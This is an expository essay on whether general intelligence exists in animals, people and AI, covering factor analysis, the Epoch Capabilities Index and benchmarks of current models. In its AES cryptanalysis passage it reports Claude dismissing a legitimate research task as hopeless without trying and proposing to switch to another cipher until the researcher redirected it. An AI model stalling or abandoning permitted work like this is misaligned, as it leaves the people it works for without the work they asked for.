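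What we can learn from a missing ability depends on why it is missing. Vampire bats probably fail to learn taste aversions because they don't need them, so an engineer can't infer from this whether a broader learner is possible. If animals were instead specialised because learning more broadly always takes too much energy, memory or time, a machine might face the same limit. The experiments on rats, bats and birds show that animals learn some things more easily than others, but they don't measure how much energy, memory or time an animal would need to learn everything equally well.

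Known animals are also a less varied sample of minds than they seem. They are all related, and they all evolved under the same pressure to survive and leave descendants, so a million species are not a million independent examples of how a mind can develop. An engineer can choose a different aim, such as good performance on as many tasks as possible. The resulting system would still depend on its training, so it would probably be specialised in the mild sense, but its range of abilities could be very different from any animal's.

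Even within this sample, some minds are much broader than others. People can learn to read, fly aircraft and echolocate, although they did not evolve to read or fly. The broadest learner that evolution happened to produce is unlikely to be the broadest possible. This is a reason to expect that broader minds could exist, but we can't infer from it how much broader they could be or how hard they would be to build.

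## Whether test scores reveal one general ability

Psychologists have their own evidence for general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and concluded that a single general ability, which he called g, contributes to all mental performance. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in animals and in AI models.

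### From correlations to a factor

Spearman compared how well pupils did in different subjects. The table shows the correlations between six of his measures. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of results rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no tendency to do so. "Pitch" is the ability to tell musical notes apart.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
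|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| **Loading on g** | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Suppose each result depends on one general ability plus something specific to that subject. A subject's *loading* is its correlation with the general ability, and the correlation between any two subjects should be the product of their loadings. Three subjects are enough to work backwards. Multiplying the correlation of classics with French by that of classics with maths, then dividing by the correlation of French with maths, leaves the square of the loading for classics:

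0.83 × 0.70 ÷ 0.67 = 0.87

The loading is therefore about 0.93. Other trios of subjects give slightly different answers, and factor analysis finds the loadings that best fit the whole table. The loadings in the bottom row fit it well. For example, the predicted correlation between French and music is 0.88 × 0.65 = 0.57, which is what Spearman found, and none of the 15 predictions is wrong by more than about 0.06.

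Squaring a subject's loading gives the share of the differences between pupils in that subject that the factor accounts for. This share is 92% for classics and 42% for music, and it averages 63% over the six measures. In modern intelligence tests, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60%, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

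Such percentages are easy to misread. Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

With six tests and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the first principal component captures 58% of the variance. With no correlation it still captures 17%, because the largest of six components always captures at least a sixth. Researchers therefore often compare their result with random data of the same size, a check known as parallel analysis.

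Even in people, one factor does not explain all the correlations between test scores. Cyril Burt and other psychologists found that similar tests correlate more strongly than the product of their loadings on g predicts. Most current models, including the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory that Hendrycks and colleagues used to define AGI, therefore place several broad abilities below g.

### Four explanations of the same pattern

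A factor can summarise scores without causing them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. If the readings of several thermometers rise and fall together, their common factor is temperature, a real quantity that causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many figures that tend to move together, but it does not make companies profitable.

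Spearman thought g was like temperature. If so, raising g should improve performance on every test, and among people with the same level of g, scores on unrelated tests should not correlate. Psychologists have suggested that g might be the speed at which the brain processes information, working memory capacity, control of attention, or how well mitochondria supply cells with energy. Van der Maas and colleagues object that a century of research has produced no agreement on which of these, if any, is right.

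#### Overlapping processes

Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of the mind's many small processes, which he called bonds. Suppose there are 100 independent processes, each test uses 50 of them chosen at random, and a person's score is the sum of how well those 50 work. Any two tests share about 25 processes, so their correlation is about 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. With six such tests, the first component accounts for about 58% of the variation, even though all six share only one or two processes.

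On this theory, the correlations would disappear if psychologists could design tests that each measured only one process. Critics have objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings, and that brain damage sometimes causes specific problems rather than a general decline. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all the facts behind these criticisms are well established. A more basic weakness is that Thomson did not identify the processes, which makes the theory hard to test.

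#### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and others proposed a third explanation, *mutualism*, in 2006. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean. The equation comes from models of species that benefit one another:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over every other ability j

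Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the level it would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

A person might reach 100 in reasoning and 50 in vocabulary if neither ability helped the other. If each adds a fifth of its own level to the other, she ends up with about 115 and 73. Among many people whose unaided levels are unrelated but equally varied, the final levels would have a correlation of 0.38. This correlation comes from the two abilities helping each other develop, and nobody in the model has a general ability.

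Mutualism and Spearman's theory can predict the same correlations between test scores, so researchers need to follow people over time to tell the theories apart. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning puzzles, and those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model with a single growing ability. This is good evidence that the two abilities are linked as they develop, but the study covered only those two abilities over a short period, and the researchers did not train one to see whether the other improved.

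#### A shared bottleneck

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's *process overlap theory* is a more specific version of Thomson's idea. They propose that most tests require some of the processes that control attention, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction, and also skills particular to words, numbers or shapes. In their theory, no single process is used in every test.

They also hold that strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. Suppose a puzzle requires someone to rotate shapes in her head while keeping track of several rules. If she has a 90% chance of managing the shapes and a 50% chance of keeping track of the rules, her chance of solving the puzzle is 45%. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50%. Weak attention would therefore limit scores on many kinds of test, and the theory predicts that tests demanding more attention will have higher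 loadings. Repeating a list of digits backwards does have a higher loading than repeating it forwards, although other theories could account for that too. Conway and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know which attention processes matter most. The brain areas that are more active during many kinds of difficult task might carry out some of these processes.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Three of the four don't require a single general ability, so the correlations by themselves are weak evidence for one. But none of them implies that people are narrow, since a mind with many separate parts can still be broad.

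### The search for g in animals

Researchers can test whether the pattern depends on language or schooling by studying animals. They have studied mice most often, usually with tests that include mazes, telling smells apart and learning to avoid a shock. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, review many of these experiments and report that one factor generally accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation in scores. In the largest experiment, on 241 mice, it accounted for 38%. Another experiment, on 60 mice, found no general factor. In a third, on 43 mice, the factor did not simply reflect how fearful the animals were or how well they could run and balance.

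The results for apes and monkeys are less consistent. A study of 22 cotton-top tamarins found a general factor over 11 tasks. In a 2010 study, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and did not find a single factor in either group. In a 2014 study, William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks, mostly from the same set, and did find one. The two teams used different statistical methods, and Herrmann's had sorted the tasks into categories beforehand. Their negative result for children is a reason to be cautious about the one for chimpanzees.

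#### Comparing species

Researchers have also asked whether some species do better than others on all kinds of problem. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, collected earlier experiments on 24 genera of primates. These covered nine kinds of problem, such as moving food around an obstacle, using tools and remembering where a reward was hidden. The researchers gave each genus a single overall score, and great apes scored highest. The scores correctly predicted which of two genera had done better in a particular procedure in 194 of 229 comparisons, or 85%. Allowing each genus to have special strengths in some kinds of problem did not make more of these predictions correct.

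The 85% is somewhat inflated, because Deaner and colleagues calculated the scores from the same comparisons they were predicting. Many of the experiments were also small. One included just one orangutan, one chimpanzee and one gorilla. Even so, it would be surprising for one score to predict the results this well if each genus had its own unrelated set of talents.

In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) compared primate species using published reports of behaviour instead of laboratory tests. They searched more than 4,000 articles for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from others, using tools, and extracting hidden food, and added published reports of deception. They corrected the counts for how much each species had been studied. Across 62 species, all five measures correlated with one another (0.51 to 0.74), and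 one component accounted for 65% of the variation. That component was almost unrelated to the size of a species' social groups. High scores seem to have evolved separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes.

These counts measure what animals did rather than what they could have done. A species might use few tools because it has little need for them. But Reader and colleagues found that their general score was also related to brain volume and to how well the species learned in captivity. Those relationships would be unlikely if the score reflected only the habits of the animals or of the people watching them.

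#### How weak correlations can produce a strong-looking factor

Studies that test individuals from several species together have given less support to g. One reanalysis of 99 primates from seven species, tested on 17 tasks, found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are noisier than species averages, and that differences between closely related species may be too small to detect. They conclude that animal minds combine specialised and general processes, but acknowledge that researchers still need to check whether the general factor corresponds to reasoning and flexible behaviour.

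Their critics think this mistakes a pattern in the scores for a process in the mind. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017) object similarly in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Some researchers who find a factor are now similarly cautious. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* describes the factor found in dogs as "presently only a statistical construct" until further tests can validate it.

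In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between pairs of animal abilities. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), and they concluded that support for general intelligence in animals was relatively weak.

This result and the mouse experiments conflict less than they seem to, because one factor can explain a third of the variation in a set of tests that are only weakly related. If every pair of tests in a set of five had a correlation of 0.185, the first component would account for 35% of the variation, which is in the middle of the usual range for mice. It would account for 20% even if the tests were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.185, an animal's score on one test accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores on another.

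Unreliable tests may make the correlation look weaker than it is. If half the variation in each score were random error, a true correlation of 0.37 would shrink to 0.185. But even a correlation of 0.37 in animals would be well below those Spearman found in pupils.

### One dimension in language models

A large collection of AI models can also serve as a population, with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of school subjects. Early analyses disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). The factors were correlated. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

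Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in language models' scores on 12 tests. A statistical model with only that factor fitted the data poorly, so they added a smaller factor for knowledge, reading and writing. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that one component captured about 80% of the variation in scores on the benchmarks they studied. Within a family of similar language models, that component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

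*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The researchers call this strong evidence for a general capability, but also a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

The disagreement over the number of factors may come from the choice of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different selection. Ten benchmarks of difficult written questions can't reveal an ability that none of them requires. They also overlap in Thomson's sense, since every one requires a model to understand the question and follow instructions.

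#### The dimension named after Claude

The research institute Epoch AI looked for variation in benchmark scores that the general dimension doesn't explain. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Google's Gemini 3, analysed benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variation, and every benchmark with a large influence on it, from science questions to programming, had a positive weight.

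The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weight to tasks that require a model to act, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The analyst could not explain this pattern until a colleague said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

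Most models have not taken most benchmarks, so Epoch filled each gap with an estimate from the most similar cases. These estimates could make the scores look more orderly than they are.

Epoch uses the second component to distinguish two explanations of the first. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

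### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch publishes a scale of the general dimension, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combined 39 benchmarks at the time of the Claude analysis, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven more had been added. The index allows comparison between old and new models, which is difficult with a single benchmark because one that was hard a few years ago may be too easy to separate today's models, and the old models were never tested on today's benchmarks.

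The solution is to estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the capability of the models together. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve, which has the general form

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If s is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 10 points below it 27%. If s is 0.3, the same two models should score 95% and 5%, so the benchmark separates them better but soon becomes too easy as capability rises.

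Models that have taken several benchmarks let Epoch put all the results on one scale. If an old model and a middling one took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one took a hard test, we can compare the old and new models through the middling one. The equations would work equally well if every C and D were shifted by the same amount, so Epoch fixes the scale, which has no maximum, by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

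A ten-point difference on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The size of a step depends on the assumptions behind the scale. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. AlphaFold, for example, would be no use on most of these benchmarks.

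### Ability or size

Models differ enormously in size, training data and date, and these differences alone could produce the correlations between their test scores. Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size is correlated with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks in different fields as between those in the same field. But Epoch AI cautions that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any test. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, which would beat GPT-2 XL at practically everything.

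A model's size, meaning the number of adjustable values in it, seems to be part of the explanation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so size accounts for about half of the variation in that factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size accounted for only a quarter of the variation in the general factor. Size is a crude measure, however, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data.

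The 156 models are also not independent examples. Many are versions of one another, and developers train on much of the same text, copy each other's methods and try to improve on all the same benchmarks.

Size and general ability can both explain the scores. If larger networks do better at everything because they learn more useful patterns from the same data, then size is a cause of general ability. In the contingent explanation, a bigger budget instead pays for separate improvements in programming, mathematics and vision. Correlations between finished models can't distinguish these two explanations. To do that, researchers would have to keep size and computing power fixed, train a model on one kind of task, and see whether it improved at others.

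### What a general factor leaves out

A general factor describes how the members of a population differ, not how broad their abilities are. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes this point about Spearman's g, which "does not provide a measure of the *generality* of an agent". Imagine a hundred copies of a chess program running on computers of different speeds. The fastest would do best at openings, endgames and chess puzzles, so there would be a very strong general factor, although none could do anything but play chess. A hundred identical copies of a polymath would have no general factor, because they would not differ.

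The general factor is compatible with Kelly's view, taken from engineering, that a design has to give up some abilities to gain others. Households with high incomes tend to spend more on both housing and cars, so spending on the two is positively correlated, even though each household has less to spend on a car if it buys a bigger house. Similarly, people or models with more resources might do better on every test even if each of them faced a trade-off between abilities.

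The general factor ranks test-takers on the tests someone chose. In people, this ranking helps to predict how they will do at school and at work. But a test that everyone fails contributes nothing to the factor, because scores that are all zero can't correlate with anything. Chollet's example of packing shapes in four dimensions is close to such a test for people. If psychologists added a thousand tasks to an intelligence test and everyone failed them, the general factor and every person's rank would stay the same.

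## How broad and how uneven current AI systems are

To test premise B3, that AI systems are specialised, we have to look at what single models can do, because a general factor can't show how broad any one system is. In 2017 Chollet could point to systems that only played Go or only sorted images. Today's leading systems are language models, which developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A success is evidence of breadth only if a general-purpose model achieved it without people doing the hard part.

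### Mathematics, ciphers, software and office work

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by one unreleased model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the company had given it about 4,000 problems and that the papers fall into 372 families of results. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single *agent*, a model that works through a task by itself and chooses its own steps. One of the few exceptions was a paper that a person edited to make it easier to read. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and many of the proofs come with a version that a computer can check.

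OpenAI calls this an "internal frontier model" and doesn't say whether it had special training in mathematics. An earlier OpenAI model settled Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company was more explicit about that model, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats the result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematical research. In August 2026, an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, produced ten more results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says finding all the solutions cost roughly $2,000. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts.

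Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, had already found security flaws in a great deal of software before the company's researchers tried it on the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the model's attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that nobody had exploited. This reduced the expected amount of computation needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. A team of agents did the work in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, using mathematical software and published papers. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave general advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

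A later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, has beaten experts at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran them. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that the model also improved on experts' solutions in 86 of 100 scientific programming tasks. Agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working program, which was then scored on hidden tests.

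OpenAI built a test of office work called GDPval from tasks in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In September 2025 the best model did at least as well as the professional 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 the following March. Each model received a complete written brief, so the test did not cover finding out what a client wants.

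If "specialised" means narrow, as it did for a Go program, B3 is now false. The most impressive results are in mathematics, cryptography, programming and AI research, which a defender of B3 could fairly call closely related, since they all use symbols and their answers can often be checked. But the office work is different, and the same models also translate, give advice and discuss history. The similarity between those four fields is still a reason to look for the models' weaknesses in other kinds of task.

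### Ten abilities, one of them missing

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI comes with scores for two models on its ten abilities, each worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
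| Retrieving old memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics up to calculus and none for storing memories, which includes recalling the gist of a film or sticking to a user's corrections over time. If the overall score were a geometric mean of the scores for each ability, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that current AIs are narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter on some tasks.

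Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions should count as generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. Developers partly compensate by letting models read very long documents or look things up in stored notes, but Reynolds regards this as faking persistence. The human evidence is less clear-cut. Henry Molaison lost almost all ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, yet he scored 112 on an IQ test two years later. Few people would say he had lost his general intelligence, though he could never have learned a new profession.

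OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-5, so these scores are a baseline rather than a description of AI in December 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues list no newer model on their website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the original table.

### Puzzles that come without instructions

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with his 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Each puzzle in the test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and knowing a lot of facts doesn't help. One puzzle might require filling in enclosed shapes, and another continuing a pattern behind an obstacle.

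GPT-4o scored about 5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The average person who tried it scored about 60%, while o3 scored about 3%. By the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2, at $1.87 per puzzle.

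o3's score fell from 75.7% on the first set of puzzles to 3% on the second, which suggests that much of what it had learned applied only to puzzles like those in the first set. But later models caught up within about a year, which shows that the second set was not beyond the reach of language models. Companies know these tests well and can train models on any number of similar puzzles, so a high score may partly reflect practice.

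ARC-AGI-3, the collection of puzzle games that Liu and colleagues used to study people, is harder to prepare for, because the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. The score for a level is based on the square of the ratio of human moves to model moves, so a model that takes ten times as many moves as a person gets 1%. When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1% overall, though people could finish all the games.

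Some of the difficulty came from the set-up. OpenAI later reported that changing two settings made GPT-5.6 score higher and play more efficiently. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other enabled compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. But needing such settings is itself a weakness, similar to the gap in memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found.

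### Moving around in the world

Physical skill is another weak area, and Hendrycks and colleagues' scores don't cover it. A language model can write a good plan for cleaning a kitchen, but it would need training in how to move a robot's arms to carry out the plan. People have written down far less about how to move than about how to think, so engineers have to collect much of the training data themselves.

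Knowledge from text and pictures helps with some of this. In 2023, Google DeepMind took a model trained on text and images from the internet and trained it further to control a robot arm. The resulting system, RT-2, succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier system that had not learned from the internet. For example, it could pick out an object that might serve as a hammer, though nobody had shown it that task. But it did not learn any new movements from the internet.

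Chollet's 2019 example of broad generalisation was a robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence came fairly close with π0.5, a model that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, although it still made mistakes. Only 2.4% of the examples in its first stage of training showed the kind of robot it controlled doing housework. The rest came from other robots, other tasks and the internet, and the model would have generalised less well without them.

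### Work that nobody can score automatically

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can train a model by having it attempt such tasks millions of times and learn from every success. There is no such check for a business strategy or a novel.

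Two tests of judgement in AI research illustrate the gap. In TasteVal, where each experiment produced a score, Opus 5.5 beat the experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and took as correct the one experienced researchers preferred after discussing their disagreements. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Random guessing would match or beat Fable 5's result about 4% of the time.

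The comparison isn't perfect, because the two tests used different models and asked for different kinds of judgement. The researchers may also be wrong about some proposals and the model right. Nobody can settle that without carrying out the research, which is why such tasks are hard to train for.

Anthropic's work on another cipher, AES, had the same problem. AES protects much of the world's data, and cryptographers often study weakened versions of it. When a researcher asked Claude to improve on the best attacks, it gave up, reporting that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher told it that models tend to dismiss such problems as impossible without trying. When Claude later proposed switching to a different cipher, the researcher told it not to. Claude then found an attack on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds that was 200 to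 800 times faster than the previous best. The researcher supplied no technical ideas, but did judge that the problem was worth pursuing. Two people then spent nearly a month checking that the attack was correct.

### Why the models are broad

This mixture of breadth and weakness has three common explanations. The models may have learned methods that carry over between fields. Their training may cover so much of what people write that few tasks are new to them. Or they may be like the hypothetical switchboard, with many specialists sharing one set of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The most useful evidence comes from tasks that were absent from the training data.

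#### New problems and old methods

The mathematics results show that models don't just repeat answers they have seen. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten problems from their own research for a challenge called First Proof and kept the solutions private. An unreleased OpenAI model probably solved at least five within a week, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the ten had been open for years before the mathematicians who set them found solutions.

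But known methods can solve a new problem. Claude found its attack on HAWK after an extensive review of the literature, and earlier researchers had proved that a symmetry of this kind would make an attack possible. Its attack on AES extended a long line of published work. Human experts work in much the same way, so the results are no less impressive, but we can't infer from them how a model would do in a field with no literature.

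It is also hard for outsiders to know what a model has seen. The model behind the October manuscripts had solved the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier, proving that the equations of fluid motion can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the question as about 90 years old. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a colleague had spent almost a year on related work and had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of asking whether the model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says it did not answer his question about training.

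#### A language with almost no written record

A cleaner test uses Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences. They scored translations out of 100 by how closely the spelling matched a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang. A person who learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

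This is real learning of an unfamiliar task, quite close to the human level, by a model now several generations old. Seth Aycock and colleagues found in 2024 that most of the benefit came from the book's example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. So the models learned more from examples, as they do in training, than by following rules. They also lose the skill when the conversation ends and need the book again to regain it.

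#### Signs of coverage

A language model's accuracy can depend on how common the right answer is, which shouldn't happen if the model has learned only general methods. Tom McCoy and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) by asking GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the steps are the same. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length, did much better, but its accuracy still fell from 92% on likely sentences to 47% on unlikely ones.

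Laura Ruis and colleagues found evidence for both explanations in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They estimated which training documents had most influenced a model's answers. In the smaller of their two models, those documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions but only 7% of the mathematical ones. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers tended to show how to do that type of calculation, and the same ones often influenced the answers to several questions. The models depended on having seen the method, but could apply it to new numbers.

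#### Shared parts

In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues tested whether training in one field improves performance in others by comparing models trained with and without computer code. Adding code raised scores for reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and for world knowledge by up to 4.2%, relative to training on text alone. A collection of separate specialists would not benefit in this way. These gains were modest, though, while programming performance improved twelvefold, so most of what the models learned from code helped only with programming.

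Studies of the inside of language models suggest that a broadly capable model can be made of narrow parts. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with many simple rules, such as one that responds when the result falls within a certain range. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found a part of Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps add numbers ending in 6 and 9. The same part was active when the model worked out what year a volume of a journal came out, a task that doesn't look like addition. Here many tasks draw on the same small parts, whereas the switchboard sends each question to a single program.

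These experiments favour a combination of the first two explanations. Coverage accounts for much of the uneven ability profile, since models are strongest where people have written most or where developers can generate practice automatically. It can't be the whole explanation, because models also solve problems that nobody had solved before and learn from a book about a language that barely appears in their training data. Researchers can't say how much of the newest models' abilities each explanation accounts for, since the leading companies don't publish their training data.

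### Whether general intelligence has already arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI already has human-level general intelligence. In an account for the university, Johnson describes their three increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes a gold-medal performance at an olympiad, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues say leading language models have reached the first two.

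They also argue that general intelligence need not exceed human ability, and that many qualities we associate with human thought are not essential to it. Their case has since become stronger, because solving the Navier–Stokes problem is arguably a third-level achievement.

The weak point in Chen and colleagues' argument is the claim that we should judge AI by the same evidence as people. If a student wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad, we can assume that she will also remember what we told her yesterday, because these abilities nearly always go together in people, though not in AI. Chollet objected to measuring skill for much the same reason. Chen and colleagues could answer that lasting memory is inessential to general intelligence, and Molaison's case gives them some support.

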